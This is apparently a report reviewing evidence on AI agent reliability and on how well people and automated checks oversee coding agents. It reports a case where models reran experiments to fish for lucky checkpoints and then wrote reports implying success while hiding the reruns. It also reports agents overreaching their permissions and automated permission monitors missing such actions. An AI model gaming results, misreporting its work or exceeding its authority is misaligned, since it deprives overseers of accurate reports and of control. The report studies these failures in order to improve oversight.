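A machine can also get bad information about a familiar situation. For AI agents that work through software, it can come from the tools they depend on, such as databases and web searches. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, including failed logins and tool errors, with a probability of 20%. They scored each agent by dividing its accuracy with the faults by its normal accuracy, so an agent that fell from 90% to 72% would score 0.8. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1.

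That result is encouraging, but timeouts and error messages are obvious failures. A sensor that returns a believable wrong number is much harder to deal with. On Qantas flight 72, the electronics mislabelled some data, so the aircraft's computers misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The errors were brief enough to get past the checks that should have rejected them.

Comparing two sensors can catch some silent faults. Boeing's revised MCAS does not act if its two angle sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, but this would not help if ice froze both at the same wrong angle. Checking the sensors against other information might help in that case. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the sensor readings on the flights that crashed. She would have seen an apparent stall from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and concluded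 that the sensor was broken.

Testers have to feed a machine wrong but plausible values to find out how it handles silent faults. They also need to vary the size of the error, because a machine may reject an altitude that is wrong by 10,000 feet but accept one that is wrong by 300 feet.

### Longer tasks and time horizons

Longer tasks give an AI agent more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can spoil more earlier work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the effect of task length with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

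METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against the human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

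In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to figures from METR that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. The model was therefore expected to fail one in five tasks that would take a person less than half an hour. These two points imply a β of about 0.81. Extending the curve gives a 90% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds:

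| Required success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% (extrapolated) | about 9 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | about 30 seconds |

The 99% horizon in the last row is not reliable. METR does not publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The table still shows why a designer has to choose a success rate before asking what length of task a machine can do.

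A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. Its measured horizon was 25 minutes, which suggests that some short tasks were hard for other reasons.

Models have improved considerably since then. In METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about five hours. This estimate is rough, though METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates.

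The report also covered tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon therefore measures performance on tasks, mostly in software, that have clear instructions and checkable results. METR says that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

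Estimates of the horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. If success rates barely change over that range, a small error in the measured rate can move a horizon at a stricter threshold, such as 80%, by many minutes.

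Horizons may be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the way Naam converted general capability scores into horizons, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if these problems explain most of the gap, a designer would do better to test a machine on a sample of the actual work than to take a task length from METR's chart.

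### Different results on repeated runs

An AI agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running the agent on each task several times and calculating the share of successes, p. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They average the scores over all tasks.

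Two agents can each get 80% of a company's refund requests right but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at the same 80% of requests and always fails at the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every request, its consistency is 0.36 over many runs, and it would get a given request right five times in a row only 33% of the time.

The first agent is easier to supervise, because the company can learn which requests to send to a person. Running the second agent five times on each request and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 94%, while repetition does not improve the first agent's accuracy. Majority voting works only if the company compares the answers before it pays any refunds.

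Real agents are somewhere between the two. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes it harder for a supervisor to recognise when a run is going wrong.

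The researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever they could to reduce variation. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a result. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with a 50% chance of passing one run has only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

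### Confidence that does not track correctness

A supervisor could cope with an unreliable machine if it reported low confidence in its wrong answers. Two properties of its confidence matter here, calibration and discrimination. A machine is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

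A machine's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. If the machine gets 80% of cases right and reports 80% confidence every time, its confidence is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

To divide the work, a designer needs a machine with good discrimination. Suppose a machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and hands the 200 it is least confident about to a person. With good discrimination, those 200 might include 80 of the errors, leaving 20 among the 800 cases the machine keeps, an error rate of 2.5%. With no discrimination, they would include about 20 errors, and the machine would still get 10% of its remaining cases wrong.

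Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on the general tasks, where it has worsened in some of the newest models. A company that upgrades its model for better calibration could therefore get one that is worse at choosing cases for people to check.

Faulty tests can also make a machine look overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. An agent that confidently gave the right answer to a task with a wrong key would lose marks for both accuracy and calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, calibration was one of the measures that improved most.

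### Whether a system can report its own failure

Declining to answer, or abstaining, is the simplest way for a machine to signal that it has reached its limits. *AbstentionBench* found that even the leading models of mid-2025 had trouble abstaining, and that larger models were no better. Training models to reason step by step made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. Carefully written instructions helped, but the researchers doubted that instructions alone would make models abstain reliably.

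*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could detect that a question had no answer and still gave one. A two-stage correction made them significantly better at declining to answer without making their reasoning worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a change in training can also help. The failure to abstain therefore results at least partly from what developers reward, and newer models may do better than those of 2025.

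Reporting a failure after long and expensive work is a different test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable's technique did not improve performance.

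Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. They had rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both also described their new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that much of the work was not new.

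Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look like an improvement. If the method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a supervisor could not see the failure in the final report but could find it in the working notes and the list of experiments. Anyone who gives an agent such work needs access to those records and time to check them, and that time reduces what the agent saves.

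### Graceful degradation and handing control back

Engineers say a machine degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually, instead of collapsing, as conditions get worse. To measure this, they need to test several levels of difficulty. If a camera system detects 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 90% in light mist, those two results don't show whether it would detect 80% or only 10% in thicker fog. Rabanser and colleagues used one fault rate and one level of change to the data format. Their scores measure how much accuracy the agents lost at those levels, but don't show whether a slightly higher fault rate would have caused a collapse.

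Bainbridge objected to graceful decline because it hides faults from the person monitoring the machine. This objection applies to machines that decline without any sign. A machine can avoid the problem by attempting less and making the change obvious. For example, a car in fog can slow down and display the reason.

The alternative is to hand control back to a person, which works only if the machine detects its limits early enough. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) in fog that limits its camera's range to 120 metres. It detects a stopped lorry at that distance and immediately alerts the driver. If she takes three seconds to respond, close to the average in takeover experiments, the car covers 90 metres and has 30 left. It needs about 64 metres to stop under firm braking on a dry road, so it hits the lorry even though both the machine and the driver responded as planned.

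The car has to react to the fog before any hazard appears. If it had slowed to 25 metres a second (56 mph), a three-second response would have been just enough. A driver who needed eight seconds would be safe only at about 13 metres a second (29 mph). Slowing down and handing control back to the driver therefore work better together than separately, but the car will do neither if it mistakes the fog for an empty road instead of detecting that its camera's range has become too short.

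AI agents' confidence ratings can also come too late. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after they had finished a task. That would be early enough to hold back a doubtful report, but not to stop a refund the agent had already paid. An agent that takes irreversible actions needs to estimate its chance of success before each one, and scoring well on confidence ratings made after a task does not show that it can.

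The person must also be able to handle the situation when the machine hands back control. Boeing's designers and test pilots expected that if MCAS failed, pilots would follow an existing checklist for unwanted trim movements. But the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also set off alarms and false instrument readings, so the pilots were already overloaded with problems to diagnose when the nose began to drop. A test that simulated only the trim failure would have made the handover look much easier.

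Some machines don't need to hand control back to a person because their surroundings are simple. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of a lift, which moves in an empty shaft and opens its doors only at certain floors. Engineers can list nearly everything that might happen to a lift, but they cannot do this for a car in city traffic, where a machine is also most likely to need help.

### What tests miss

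A test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. After a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the cockpit door opened automatically, as designed for a loss of pressure. It slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Both doors presumably worked in tests, but apparently nobody had tested them together in that situation.

More testing under the same conditions does not show how often a machine will fail under different ones. If a machine completes 1,000 independent trials in clear weather without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in clear weather is below about 0.3%, but the trials provide no upper bound on its failure rate in fog.

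For the most serious failures, even testing under the right conditions would take too long. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that figure with the same confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such an error. So they have to rely partly on analysing how components can fail, which again depends on what they foresee.

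Developers also replace AI systems so often that test results can quickly become outdated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained too few long tasks. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year. A division of work based on last year's tests could leave people doing tasks that a machine now does well.

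It could also leave them watching for the wrong errors. Suppose a company replaces a model that gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong with one that gets 50 wrong. Those 50 could all be cases that the old model also got wrong, or they could all be cases that it got right. In the second situation, a supervisor who had learned where the old model failed would be checking the wrong cases, and she couldn't tell this from the improved average. Running both models on the same cases and comparing their errors would reveal the change before she started working with the new model.

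## Experiments on people overseeing AI systems

People who supervise AI agents often do two jobs. They approve or refuse individual actions while the agent is working, such as deleting a folder, and they review its finished work. In experiments, people have missed many errors in both jobs, for different reasons.

### Approving single commands

Anthropic tested the first job with its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

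Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers and the check also tended to miss the same commands. The check let 116 through, and testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. Adding a person to the check would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, the share would have fallen to 9.5%, the product of their average miss rates.

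Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, though tiredness may not be the only cause. As in the vigilance experiments, someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has learned to expect another. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic did not report how it chose when to make the swap.

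The figure of 13.6% may be too low for people doing their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. It could also be too high, because the test commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones may be harder to spot and are probably rarer than one per session. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. It did not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so nobody can tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse anything. The check would still have let 11% of the commands through, as the blogger Simon Willison pointed out.

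*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people did much better. It asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

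Yan's participants had several advantages. Nearly 40% of the requests they reviewed were overreaching, the descriptions were in plain language, and they finished in about 11 minutes with no other work to do. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass. The two experiments show that the detection rate depends heavily on the setting, and neither gives a figure that a designer could apply to another workplace.

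### How often the automated check fails

In March 2026, Anthropic had published less favourable results for its check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

The miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the check might miss more often.

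The check runs a quick filter on each action, then a slower stage that reasons about anything the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but more than doubled the miss rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic wrote that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it again recommended that people review such changes themselves. The testers' poor results do not contradict this advice, which applies to people who read each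 request carefully. But an organisation that follows it needs evidence that its reviewers do read requests this way.

Miss rates were much higher in an independent test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files from a set of experiments. Only deleting the user's own files counted as allowed, but the request didn't say so. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far (54%), while Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The three checks also blocked 10% to 37% of allowed actions.

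The checks did badly mainly because they lacked information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers wrote the limits into the requests, miss rates on the same recorded actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no actions outside them.

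Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but the stronger model returned a refusal instead of a verdict for all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

Users often know the limits they forgot to write down, which gives them an advantage over any automated check. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how often a user would notice in time that the files belonged to somebody else.

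### Reviewing finished work

Finished work usually comes with some evidence that it is correct, and the reviewer has to decide whether that evidence is enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six short tasks using a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in another two. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

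In one task, the agent had to write code to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how many defects people would find in other code.

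The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. Most of the failures came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, however, the programmer had the evidence on the screen and did not realise what it meant.

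The programmers usually did not realize they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more, because correcting a defect also takes time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

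An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with failing tests, the programmers fixed 12 of 24 defects, or 50%. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11, or 9%, but only six people contributed to that figure. The pattern resembles the complacency experiments, in which people monitored a machine better when its reliability kept changing. Across all the tasks, the programmers caught about 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards, so any lasting effect must be small.

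Longer work is harder to review because the reviewer may have to search through dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that finds information on the web. They designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the steps behind each. Twelve people used both this display and the ordinary one to decide whether the agent's answers were right.

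Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer, down from 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, and this may have reassured them.

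Reviewing everything can also be discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the system was likely to grade wrongly, which required knowing its weaknesses.

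### Why the two jobs need separate measurement

A person approving a command decides before it runs, usually within seconds, and can prevent harm. A person reviewing finished work has more time and can examine the result, but cannot always undo what the agent did to produce it. An agent might delete a colleague's files while writing an excellent report, and someone who read only the report would not find out. Someone who approved every command correctly could still let the faulty billing code through, because writing a file is harmless in itself.

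People doing the two jobs also see different information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. A longer description may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the full invoice records. The user can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

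People who review finished work, by contrast, may see every step and not know which one matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents as they run. The testers' results suggest that this supervision is also unreliable, at least when it consists of responding to a long series of requests.

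A detection rate for approving commands is therefore a poor guide to the rate for reviewing finished work, and vice versa. The programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects and the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the people, errors and settings all differed. None of these experiments measured both jobs in the same people. An organisation that relies on both would need to test them separately, planting dangerous requests for one and hidden defects for the other. It would also need a false alarm rate for each, because refusing a harmless command may make the agent try once more, while rejecting sound work can waste a day.

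### Whether a person and an AI system do better together

Many other experiments have compared people and AI systems working together with each working alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 of them in a meta-analysis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

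Whether combining people with an AI system helped depended on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46. When the AI system outperformed people, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The people improved with help, but they also overruled the system when it was right. According to the paper, people who were worse than the system at the task were also bad at judging when to trust it.

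The losses were mostly in making decisions, and there were gains in creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and her colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems had solved the problem.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The interval includes the earlier figure of 0.23, so there is no clear sign that the loss has grown. Combinations did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task, but this result was exploratory, and the experiments differed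 in many other ways.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* could be compared with an AI system working alone, and those results varied greatly. *AutoAnalysis* also checked its automated process on only small samples. Still, two reviews of largely separate evidence found the same pattern.

These averages don't directly measure supervision, because they also cover people who did the work themselves with AI assistance. They do show that an organisation needs to compare a supervised AI system with the same system running unsupervised, as well as with people working alone. If it compares the supervised system only with people working alone, it will probably find an improvement, even if the supervisor is making the system's results worse.

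### Tests of possible remedies

One remedy is to give reviewers better information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
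| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

From the first display to the last, the volunteers became better at recognising unsafe requests (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and more willing to refuse (the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it to show the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

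The better display would also take longer to review, about 55 minutes a day instead of 27 at 100 requests a day. People might read less carefully after the first few dozen requests, and a session of 12 decisions was too short to show this. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Unsafe requests would be rarer in ordinary use, so the prevalence effect would probably make people miss a larger share of them.

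Sending people fewer requests should help if fatigue is the problem. Yan tested this by having a model approve 8 harmless actions automatically, which cut the requests from 18 to 10. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to people, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% when they reviewed everything. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this does not refute Turan's simulation, in which fewer requests helped a tired reviewer. However, testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that preventing fatigue alone would have left most of the problem unsolved.

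Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who reviewed every action approved 40%. Perhaps setting rules made the first group feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Some members of that group also joined later without random assignment.

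Designers can also interrupt people to make them think before they accept an AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such interruptions have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations. But it cites a study of 373 people in which three versions of this interruption failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

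*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 people reviewing an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none. The group asked about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than the group asked about changes, but neither differed reliably from the group asked no questions.

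A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the ranking of the four groups and made the questions about assumptions look harmful. It also showed higher accuracy on flawed drafts, where the raw results showed lower accuracy. The analysis may have coded right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, in which case the questions about assumptions helped. The experiment can't show whether forced deliberation works until someone resolves this contradiction.

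Agents can also stop and ask for a check before they finish. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when agents should do this, based on how long people take to confirm a step, find an error, correct it and redo the work that followed. If an agent goes wrong at step 10 of 30, it wastes 20 steps if the check comes at the end, but only 5 if the check comes after step 15. In an experiment with 48 people, checks at the calculated points reduced the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The main result was about time, so it does not show whether these checks would help people catch more hidden defects.

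In that experiment, the agent paused on a schedule, whether or not it was unsure. Asking only when it is unsure would interrupt people less, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research liked the agent's clarifying questions. But an agent can ask at the right moment only if it can detect when it lacks information. In Yang and colleagues' tests, asking whose files to delete would have supplied the missing limit, but the agents often proposed deleting someone else's files without asking.

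## Records and surveys of systems in use

Records of real work can show how often people step in but seldom how often they should have, because nobody knows how many errors there were to catch. Researchers do know this in experiments where they plant the errors themselves. However, records cover far more people and much longer periods than experiments do, and the people in them face real consequences if they fail.

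### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. It takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that because most requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

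Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse some things. Each plan appears once, in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes users who stop paying attention to repeated requests and prefer to judge the overall strategy. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

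About 62% of users have at some time turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% figure excludes every action that these settings let through.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used an AI model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks.

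This comparison is weaker than the experiment, where the testers and the automatic check judged the same 1,053 commands. In real use, people chose which method to use, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs, as Anthropic recommends. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each method had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 caused serious harm, and the system flagged all 24. If it flagged 381 manual sessions but 1,000 automatic ones, perhaps because blocked commands make a flag more likely, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for automatic, even though the two methods were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions behind either percentage.

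People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between the user's messages.

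Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This could be a better use of attention, since users who no longer answer dozens of harmless requests have more time to watch the overall direction of the work. The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account, acknowledges that part of the rise may have come from users changing a setting to match their preferences, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder work.

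The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If those proportions held for experienced users, they would correct the agent partway through about 3% of turns. Interrupting is better suited to errors that develop over minutes, such as a misunderstanding of the task, and is too late for a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

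*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate of interruption in almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work in public. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they objected after the agent had finished, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure. These users were actively engaged, but early adopters who share their logs may be more engaged than most, and the study used an AI model to identify objections.

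Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing. Yet a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in changes written by the agent, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 in changes people wrote themselves. The people and projects also differed, so the agent may not explain the whole gap. Still, we would expect this pattern if users react to the failures they can see and miss the ones they can't.

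### What developers report about their own supervision

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The survey was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the groups.

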